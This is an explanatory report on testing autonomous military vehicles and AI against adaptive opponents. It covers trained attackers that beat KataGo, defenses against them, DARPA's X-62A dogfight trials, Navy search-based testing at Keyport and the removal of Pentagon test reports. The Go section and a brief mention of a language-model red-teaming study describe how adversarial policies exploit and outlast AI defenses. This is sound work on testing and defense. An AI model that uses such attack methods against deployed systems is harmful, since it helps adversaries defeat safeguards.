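One option is to treat opposing teams as blocks, like the days in the earlier 16-run factorial. Suppose the navy wants to compare old and new steering software in 16 free-play runs against four teams. Because the teams differ in skill, their average results have a standard deviation of 50 meters, while runs against the same team have a standard deviation of 60 meters. If two teams face the old software and the other two face the new, the estimated difference between versions has a standard error of 58 meters. If every team faces each version twice, differences in skill cancel and the standard error falls to 30 meters. Half of the teams should face the new version first,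 because teams learn as they go.

This comparison assumes that a team's skill helps it equally against both versions of the software. A trick that works only on the old version would violate that assumption, and finding one may be more valuable than the comparison. Testers should also look at each team's results separately.

Another choice is to record tactics as they emerge, noting what each team tried, when, and what the boat was doing at the time. These records don't allow a fair comparison of tactics, because teams use each tactic when it looks promising. But testers can script a promising tactic and make it a factor level in a designed experiment, running it in clear air and fog, with and without jamming. The script needs rules for reacting to the boat, because a recorded path would miss a boat that turns the other way under new software.

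Testers can also alternate scripted and free runs. They can use the scripted runs to check whether a software change or the weather has shifted the results, and take new tactics for later scripts from the free runs. If the boat averages 310 meters in scripted runs and 240 in free ones on the same days, the 70-meter gap roughly measures how much the opponents gain by choosing their own tactics.

The experiment can also vary how much preparation each opposing team gets. One team might see the boat for the first time on the day of the test, another might get a week of recordings, and a third might get a working copy of the software. The navy would then see how quickly the boat's performance falls as an enemy learns more about it, which a single average cannot show.

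### Searching over another driver's speed

Even a very limited opponent can expose many failures. *Stress Testing Autonomous Racing Overtake Maneuvers with RRT* (Bak, Betz and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated race for full-size autonomous cars. In solo qualifying, the top 14 of 16 cars had lap times within half a second of each other. When the cars raced together, the organizers disqualified 12 of the 16 teams for causing crashes.

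The researchers tested five path-planning programs on a simulator for smaller race cars. Two cars ran the same program, and the car under test started behind the other. Once per simulated second, the test software made the car in front drive either 20 percent slower or 20 percent faster than its own program commanded. With two options each second, there are about a billion possible sequences in 30 seconds.

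To search these sequences, the software described each moment by two numbers: how far around the track the tested car was and how far ahead the other car was. It picked a random point where the cars would be close together, found the nearest moment it had already simulated, and continued from there with both speeds. The comparison method chose speeds at random and went back to the start after each crash or completed lap. Averages over ten searches, each with 2,000 seconds of simulated driving, were:

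| Planning program | Crashes, random search | Crashes, guided search | Distinct crashes, random search | Distinct crashes, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane switcher | 83 | 254 | 28 | 31 |
| Gap follower | 66 | 177 | 26 | 47 |
| Disparity extender | 73 | 343 | 12 | 27 |
| Frenet planner | 201 | 423 | 23 | 69 |
| Graph planner | 24 | 34 | 5 | 6 |

The last two columns group crashes that happened close together on the track. The guided search found 1.1 to 3 times as many of these groups as random search, which for some programs is a much smaller advantage than in the raw counts. It helped mainly by reaching places that random search rarely tested. For the Frenet planner, it found 219 crashes in the second half of the lap, compared with 2 for random search, because random runs usually got that far only when the cars were well apart.

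Every racing program had completed a solo lap without crashing, and one had won a 2019 competition. Bak and colleagues warn against ranking the programs by how often they crashed, because the ones that crashed least also overtook least. A patrol boat could likewise do well against any red team by fleeing from every vessel, so testers need to measure whether it completes its mission as well as how close other vessels get to it.

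The car in front had no goal and only two possible speeds, whereas an opponent trained to win can combine many moves into a plan.

### Trained opponents that beat a Go program

The best-documented experiments with trained opponents come from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. In theory, an idealized form of this training leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so there was some reason to expect KataGo to be hard to beat.

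The researchers trained a neural network, the attacker, to play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could query the copy for its response to any position but could not see the copy's weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker started to win.

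Their first attacker, trained with 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo, won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

So the researchers trained a new attacker against the patched version. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo's strength depends on how many look-ahead steps, or "visits", it makes before a move. At 4,096 visits, where the researchers estimate it is much stronger than the best human players, the unpatched program lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

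The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs. Matches against ordinary opponents, weak or strong, would therefore have been a poor way to find this weakness. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before it lost the ring, so its estimates gave little warning either.

People had used KataGo for about three years without anyone exploiting these flaws, as far as the researchers knew, which is a good reason to add trained opponents to human red teams. A Go expert on the team then learned the attack by studying the attacker's games and, without computer help, used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. An enemy could similarly discover a tactic by computer and teach it to a boat crew.

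### Attempts to defend the program

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The existing attacker soon stopped winning against versions that used enough look-ahead. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new versions, and it won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different form of the attack.

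Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly. One was KataGo's continued training on hand-picked positions. For another, they ran nine rounds in which the defender trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved defender. Finally, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's design was the cause. They trained new attackers against each:

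| Defense | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Different network design | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round experiment is the most relevant to military testing. The final defender beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, so it would have scored well on a test that replayed every known attack. A separately trained attacker still beat it in 81 percent of games, using less than 5 percent as much computing as the defender. Most of the successful attacks were variations on capturing a ring. People could easily see what these attacks had in common, but the program did not generalize from one to the next.

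The defenses did make attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the separately trained attacker won only 4 percent of games before its progress stalled. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and they suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. Building such a collection would take much more computing, since finding attacks in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much as defending against them.

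Go could be a misleading guide to sea patrols. The attackers could play a huge number of games against an exact copy of their target, while an enemy may see the patrol boat only a few dozen times. Wind, waves and sensor noise could also disrupt an attack that depends on precision. But Go has fixed rules, few legal moves and no hidden information, which should make defense easier. The attacks also won 6.1 percent of games against one program the attacker had never played and 3.5 percent against another, so an enemy may not need an exact copy of its target.

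Similar results have appeared outside Go. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied attacks through neutral third parties, which at sea might be fishing boats hired by an enemy. Defenses that assumed a particular kind of attacker collapsed when the researchers retrained the attackers and changed their density. *GPT-Red* (2026), a study of language models, reports that when only the attackers trained, they worked mainly against the defender they had trained against. When attackers and defenders trained together, the defenders also became more resistant to attacks they had not seen. A trained opponent that fails against a new version of the boat's software may therefore just be out of date, so testers should retrain it after each update.

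### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, has run the best-known military trials of AI against opponents that fight back. Before these trials, the military had used autonomy for predictable parts of flight with known rules, such as pulling a jet up before it hits the ground, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024).

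In August 2020, eight teams entered DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest of simulated close-range air combat. The winning program, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated fights. The program always had the opponent's exact position, which no real sensor provides. Five fights are also a small sample. If the fights were independent, a pilot with a 45 percent chance of winning each one would lose all five about 5 percent of the time. Five fights also gave the pilot little opportunity to study the program and find a weakness.

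DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI software can fly with a safety pilot on board. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports 12 flights between December 1 and 16, 2022. AFRL's software fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, while DARPA's fought computer-generated "red-team" agents at close range. According to DARPA (2023), the flights used varied starting conditions and several simulated adversaries, and the team met no major problems but saw some differences from the simulations. Real flight against a simulated enemy is a useful compromise because the aircraft behaves realistically and testers can repeat the opponent's behavior exactly.

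In 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes them as the first of their kind in the air. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Such rapid changes are sensible in research, but they mean that the flights do not measure the performance of any single version.

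The Air Force also withheld the AI's win-loss record, citing national security, though officials told Breaking Defense that the AI had performed well in general. Outsiders therefore have evidence that the software can fly a dogfight safely, but almost none about how often it wins or whether pilots got better at beating it. The secrecy is understandable, since an enemy could use a list of lost fights to decide which tactics to try.

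The Air Force then began upgrading the aircraft to expand its role in testing autonomy and support more complex tests (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*). In April 2026, the upgraded X-62A used an infrared sensor to make 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Using real sensor data removes one of the biggest simplifications of the 2020 contest. How much the intercepts reveal about combat depends on how many the software attempted and how hard the targets tried to escape.

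By July 2026 an AI agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, according to DARPA (2026). A pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test several AI agents in beyond-visual-range combat involving groups of aircraft. DARPA's program manager at the time, James Valpiani, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and how far people could trust it. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* notes that AI systems now fly mock dogfights routinely.

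Group combat gives the enemy many more options. If one enemy aircraft has four choices at each of five moments, it has 1,024 possible plans. Two aircraft with the same choices have about a million joint plans. Testers will therefore have to do most of the search for dangerous tactics in simulation.

### When the opponent stops winning

One repeatable defeat proves that a weakness exists, even if the trial did not use a representative sample of enemies or the attacker was otherwise incompetent. If a red team that hides a vessel to the right can get within 60 meters of the patrol boat every time, the developers have a weakness to fix.

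A red team that finds no failures provides much weaker evidence. The lowest distance among the tactics it tried is at least as high as the lowest among all possible tactics, and may be higher. Wang and colleagues make the same point using *exploitability*, the amount that the best possible opponent could gain against a fixed strategy. A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on this amount, because a better attacker might gain more. As with an adaptive search, finding no failures doesn't set an upper limit on the failure rate, since neither the red team nor the enemy chooses tactics at random.

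Testers can make a negative result more informative by reporting how hard the opponent tried. Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by how much computing an attacker needs to win. For the boat, testers might report that three crews with a copy of the software, a simulator and two weeks to prepare never got within 200 meters. If the navy also gave the crews a version with a known weakness and they failed to find it, that result would deserve less confidence.

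Even that would not predict how a real enemy will learn. An enemy may have no copy of the software, or may get one by capturing a boat. Some methods of attack also take less work than training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one that searches for situations in which a system fails, without any training. An enemy may also have a goal the testers never scored, such as luring the boat away from a harbor entrance without coming near it.

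The enemy also continues to learn after the test ends, because every patrol shows how the boat reacts. DoD therefore recommends that red teams keep attacking autonomous systems after the armed forces have accepted them, and that the systems be monitored continuously in service. If the red team finds a new trick first, the navy can change the software or warn commanders before an enemy uses it.

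## What has been reported from uncrewed vehicle programs

Most of the evidence on trained opponents and adaptive search comes from games and simulators. A navy deciding whether to use these methods would also want to know whether the weaknesses they find appear on a real vehicle, and whether developers then fix them. Few public accounts address either question. The most detailed covers four days of trials in November 2017, when a small underwater vehicle ran scenarios from RAPT, APL's scenario-search software.

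### Four days at Keyport

Mullins's dissertation on RAPT's search methods describes the trials, which took place at the Navy's undersea test range in Keyport, Washington. The vehicle was an Iver2, about five feet long, six inches across and 60 pounds. It ran APL's own control software as a stand-in for a Navy vehicle's software. Its mission, similar to the one in APL's earlier simulations, was to survey, transmit and return without entering a no-go area.

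To make the simulation realistic, the team measured the vehicle's drag, buoyancy, speed and battery use in the Chesapeake Bay. They estimated the currents at Keyport from records of nearby monitoring stations. The simulations varied 13 factors, five fewer than in APL's earlier study, mainly because small obstacles had rarely changed the vehicle's behavior.

The team also simplified the mission for the range. They moved its elements closer together so that each run took less than 30 minutes. They could not put large obstacles in the water, and the Iver2 had no sonar to detect them, so they used no-go areas instead and gave the software detections from a simulated sonar. The trials therefore tested the real vehicle's movement, batteries and navigation in real currents, but not its ability to detect obstacles.

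The vehicle completed its survey and transmission in 93 percent of the simulated missions, but broke a safety rule in 57 percent. Range time allowed at most 24 live runs. The team planned to use 20 of them to run each scenario in Mullins's five boundary pairs twice, and to keep the other four in reserve.

They chose pairs that seemed relevant and easy to reproduce in the field. They left out software faults that occurred at random, because testing those would have taken more range time than they had. This choice was sensible for a short trial, but it made agreement between the simulation and the sea more likely. The results were:

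| Behavior that changes at the boundary | Result on the water |
|---|---|
| Whether the vehicle enters a no-go area near its first waypoint | Matched the simulation |
| Whether it abandons its second waypoint because a no-go area is too close | Changed as predicted, but the rest of the route differed |
| How much of the survey it completes before leaving to transmit | Changed only after testers altered the transmission periods |
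| Whether it resumes the survey after transmitting | Changed only after testers reduced the starting charge, and the vehicle then turned back earlier than predicted |
| Whether it has enough energy to finish if it transmits before surveying | Matched the simulation, but bad weather prevented repeat runs |

The second pair shows why testers look at both sides of a boundary. In simulation, when the no-go area was very close to the waypoint, the vehicle abandoned the waypoint and stayed safe. When the no-go area was slightly farther away, the vehicle tried to reach the waypoint and entered the area. A tester who tried only the closest placement would have seen a safe run.

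Mullins attributes the mismatches to inaccurate tide files and to a difference in speed between the real and simulated vehicles. The real vehicle behaved as if it had started with more charge and the transmission period came later, which shifted all the boundaries similarly. If the simulation puts a boundary at 15 percent charge but the real vehicle's boundary is at 12 percent, test runs at 14 and 16 percent will end the same way and testers will see no change. Runs at 10 and 20 percent would reveal the boundary, though less precisely. The cause of the shift is not entirely clear, because Mullins describes the real vehicle as faster than the simulated one in one passage and slower in two others.

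Further simulations before the trials had shown how sensitive the third and fourth pairs were, and the team had prepared wider versions of them. The adjustments were therefore partly planned, not just made to rescue failed predictions. Mullins suggests that future software should measure such a shift during the trials and correct the remaining scenarios automatically. A few calibration runs on the first day could serve the same purpose.

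Mullins concludes that the team had predicted every behavior they targeted, either in the original search or in later simulations of slight variations. This standard is generous because the variations around a single pair could include several different behaviors. By a stricter standard, two of the five pairs matched the simulation closely, one showed the intended change on a different route, and two needed adjustment. The result is still respectable for what Mullins calls the first study to use search-based testing to generate field tests.

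But all the scenarios came from RAPT, so the trials can't show that it chose better ones than a person would have. Experienced range engineers with the same 24 runs might have found the same changes in behavior, or more important ones. A fairer comparison would reserve half of the runs for scenarios that engineers had picked without seeing RAPT's results.

### Faults found and fixes not reported

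The Keyport trials confirmed at least one real fault in APL's stand-in software. When a no-go area was too close to a waypoint, the vehicle neither went around the area nor gave up on the waypoint.

*Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes another fault, found in simulation. The software planned its route as if the vehicle's exact position were always known, although the navigation system drifted. In three runs of the same scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely once, missed part of its mission once and entered a no-go area once.

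A safety margin would help with this fault. Suppose the vehicle's sideways error has a standard deviation of 30 meters as it passes a no-go area. If its planned path runs along the edge, the vehicle will be inside the area half of the time. Moving the path 60 meters away reduces that to about 2 percent.

Some of the search's findings were less novel. The simulated vehicle became trapped between barriers because its steering method treats obstacles as if they pushed the vehicle away. Mullins acknowledges that engineers already knew about this weakness.

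Mullins also explains how developers could use such results, for example by finding the approach angles and obstacle layouts that cause problems and correcting those problems in a later version. No public account seems to describe a Navy vehicle's software being changed to fix a fault that RAPT found and then being retested. Because the software at Keyport belonged to APL, the trials could not show whether an outside contractor would accept and act on RAPT's findings.

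The main benefits APL expected from RAPT also remain unmeasured. In their 2017 article, Mullins and colleagues hoped it would help solve the cost and reliability problems of testing autonomy on ranges. The 2019 article similarly describes the aim as more cost-effective field tests. Neither article compares the cost of a test program with and without RAPT. Range staff could measure the savings by counting the hours needed to find planted faults each way.

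APL delivered the software to Keyport after the trials, and Mullins expected the Navy to use it to design more tests. UST Media, a trade publication on uncrewed systems, lists RAPT among tools that are available and in use. This listing is evidence of adoption, but it does not show how many tests the Navy has designed with RAPT or what the results were.

### A toppled robot and a vehicle that learns

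Mullins also adapted the search to ground robots, including a model of a real bomb-disposal robot with five movable joints. The goal was to find out whether a fallen robot could use its joints to get upright. The robot is stable in some positions and tips over in others, so the search looked for the boundaries between them. It mapped these boundaries about ten times as fast as an older method that tried joint positions on a regular grid. This is one of the few direct comparisons of methods on a model of a real military vehicle, but both methods ran only in simulation.

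Mullins also applied RAPT to a vehicle that was learning by trial and reward. Some ways of choosing the test scenarios made the vehicle more robust, while others prevented it from settling on any consistent behavior. Mullins describes these experiments in a single paragraph, without figures.

This seriously complicates testing. If the patrol boat learned during a month of trials, each encounter would provide data on its behavior but also change that behavior, so testers would finish with a different system from the one they started with. They could freeze the software during the trials, but they would then have to decide how much to retest once learning resumed.

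### A surface boat and 64 expert scenarios

The closest published case to the patrol boat is a 29-foot autonomous rigid-hull inflatable boat. In *Path Planning and Performance Evaluation Strategies for Marine Robotic Systems*, Stankiewicz (2022) designed both the boat's route-planning software and an extended version of Mullins's search to test it. The software had to guide the boat to a destination while following the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea (COLREGS).

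The simplest simulations varied three factors: another vessel's heading, its speed and how far to one side it would pass. A group of experts and former ship captains wrote 64 scenarios for comparison with the adaptive search, which ran 3,000. The search favored conditions in which a surrogate model predicted poor performance or its predictions were uncertain, and gave some weight to conditions far from earlier runs.

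The expert scenarios covered only a small part of the factor space, and the adaptive search gave a much more detailed picture of where the software did badly. But the search had 47 times as many runs. In an even grid over three factors, 64 runs allow four values per factor, while 3,000 allow about 14. Any method with that many runs would have produced some of the extra detail. Comparing the search with 3,000 space-filling runs would show how much the adaptive method contributed.

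Stankiewicz also compared the new route planner with two more traditional ones. Each run received an overall score from 0 to 1,

score = (M + 15S + 3R)/19,

where M measures how directly the boat reached its destination, S measures safety and R measures compliance with the collision rules. Stankiewicz treated scores below 0.9 as failures worth investigating. A boat that sailed safely and directly but ignored the rules completely would score 16/19, or 0.84. A boat that was safe and obeyed the rules but wandered for so long that M was almost zero would score 18/19, or 0.95, and would not count as a failure. A navy that needs its boat to arrive on time would have to change the weights or set a separate limit for M.

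The new planner scored best in every comparison, including encounters with two vessels and with vessels that took evasive action. The safety score is weaker evidence than the collision rates, because it uses the same measure of collision risk that the new planner tries to reduce. The new planner also had the lowest collision rates, and it avoided a collision in every encounter with a single vessel, even when the other vessel broke the rules.

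The search sampled difficult conditions more heavily, so Stankiewicz weighted each result by the volume of factor space closer to that run than to any other. The weighted results estimate the share of the tested conditions in which a planner does badly, but not the share of real encounters, because ships meet much more often on some courses than on others.

Stankiewicz then tested the boat in the Chesapeake Bay in six kinds of encounter, three with one other vessel and three with two. In some of the two-vessel encounters the rules conflicted, as when a boat should hold its course for one vessel but give way to another. The trials showed that the planner could run on a real boat and gave examples of its behavior, but six kinds of encounter are too few to check the map of failures that came from thousands of simulations.

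### Checking whether a new version is worse

Stankiewicz's work is unusual because it also covers attempts to fix the failures the search found. It includes a method for finding conditions where a new version of the software performs worse.

An adaptive search may test the two versions under different conditions, so their scores are hard to compare directly. Stankiewicz fits a surrogate to each version's results and uses it to predict how that version would have scored in the other version's scenarios. Subtracting the old scores from the new ones shows where performance has fallen, and a clustering program groups the worst cases. Suppose the old patrol boat software scored 0.95 when overtaking a slow vessel, and the new version's surrogate predicts 0.70 in the same scenario. The developers would investigate overtaking even if the new version's average score had risen.

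Developers can choose how certain they want to be before they act on a predicted fall. If they investigate only when even the optimistic end of the prediction interval shows a fall, they will get few false alarms. But in trials on artificial functions, the preferred surrogate's 95 percent intervals missed only 1 to 2 percent of the true values rather than the expected 5. The intervals were wider than necessary, so the strict rule would overlook some modest falls. When simulation takes little time or compute, differential testing would be simpler.

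Testers at sea have the same problem of comparing versions, with many fewer runs. Heistand and Payne (2025), in *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres*, propose scoring each maneuver on separate objective criteria and adding the marks into an overall grade. This makes scores from different days easier to compare. Testers still need to match or randomize the encounters, because an easier mix would also raise the grade.

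### Few cases and little comparison

The public record of live tests with these methods is small. The main cases, including two from earlier sections, are:

| Vehicle | Public information on live tests | How testers chose the runs | Live comparison with another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iver2 underwater vehicle | Up to 24 runs | Adaptive search | None |
| 29-foot inflatable boat | Six kinds of encounter | Examples of standard and conflicting encounters | None reported |
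| Remote Minehunting System | Test plan with 112 mine targets | Designed experiment | None reported |
| X-62A aircraft | 27 intercepts in eight flights in 2026 | Not stated | None reported |

Published accounts of the X-62A do not show that testers used a designed experiment or a scenario search. The public material on the minehunter is more useful for learning how to plan a test than for judging whether the plan found more faults than the old approach would have. Similar accounts from allied navies are even harder to find.

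Most of these accounts also come from people with a stake in the methods. Mullins and Stankiewicz tested tools they had developed, and the Pentagon office that funded RAPT encouraged Mullins to publish. Their accounts are still valuable, and Mullins is open about the bad tide data and the adjusted scenarios. But a range that tried RAPT and found nothing useful would have little reason to write a paper about it.

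Even moderate selection of this kind can distort the record. Suppose a method helps in half of the programs that try it. If programs publish every success but only one failure in five, 83 percent of the published cases will be successes. Readers cannot estimate how strong the selection is from only two or three cases.

Security and commercial interests also limit what programs publish, especially about their most realistic tests. APL could describe the Iver2's faults in detail partly because the software was APL's own stand-in. A contractor would probably object to a similar account of its product, and a navy would not want to publish the conditions in which its patrol boat fails.

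### The withdrawal of the annual reports

The testing office's annual reports partly filled this gap by summarizing tests of major weapons, including uncrewed systems such as the Knifefish mine-hunting vehicle, the MQ-4C Triton surveillance aircraft and the MQ-25 refueling aircraft. A short summary may not describe how testers chose their runs, so a program's inclusion does not by itself show that they used a designed experiment. But the reports give outsiders an official account of the testing from a source other than the contractor or the program office.

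DOT&E's *Publications* web page used to list annual reports going back to 2000, but the office removed the links on July 30, 2026. POGO found that the page now links only to the list of programs under oversight, and opening that list requires a Common Access Card, an identity card for certain military, government and contractor personnel.

The Pentagon says it acted for security reasons. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details from the reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". An official said the office had moved the reports to a restricted site.

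This concern is reasonable for autonomous systems. If one report mentioned that a boat's cameras worked badly in fog and a later one said that its new radar was delayed, an enemy could combine the two to decide when to attack. AI makes it much easier to search 25 years of documents for such connections.

The argument is weaker for reports that have been public for years, because foreign intelligence services have had plenty of time to copy them. POGO also found that the files were still on the same website on August 17 for anyone who knew their addresses, so removing the links inconvenienced ordinary readers more than a determined adversary.

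Critics also argue that the removal is illegal. In their August letter about the staff cuts, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross pointed out that when an annual report is classified or restricted, the law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified, unrestricted version as well. POGO cites a second law that requires the Pentagon to post its mandatory reports to Congress on a public website. Because the first law lets the office keep sensitive findings in a classified version, withholding the unclassified one is harder to justify.

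Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports immediately and to explain by August 26 what analysis led to the decision. POGO's *Administration's Attacks on Pentagon Oversight Will Enable Wasteful Spending and Endanger Troops* links the removal to a Pentagon proposal that would give the department more power to refuse public records requests.

Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a research organization, told Responsible Statecraft that hiding the information proves the weapons are bad. That does not follow, since a government might also hide good results to keep an enemy uncertain. But without the reports, the public has less evidence for judging which explanation is right.

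The reports had been getting less informative before they disappeared from the website. The office withheld many findings from the public version of its 2021 report by marking them "controlled unclassified information", a label for material that is sensitive but not secret. A group of organizations objected in a letter, POGO's *Coalition Calls for Transparency in DOT&E's Annual Weapons Testing Report*. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that readers could no longer tell from the reports which weapons had done well and which badly, as they could under earlier directors such as Gilmore. The staff cuts and the shorter oversight list also leave the office with fewer programs to report on and less time to examine each one.

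The Pentagon could publish more about its methods without listing every weakness. For each program, it could give the factors, the number of runs, the statistical power and how testers chose the conditions, while keeping the detailed results restricted. Outsiders could then judge whether the test was adequate. This would still carry some risk, because an enemy could work out from the tested conditions which ones were not tested.

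For now, POGO's archive is the easiest way for the public to get the old reports. Missing annual reports are easier to spot than missing oversight lists, because the office issues the lists at irregular intervals. The archive cannot replace future reports, and the Pentagon official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not clarify whether those will be public.
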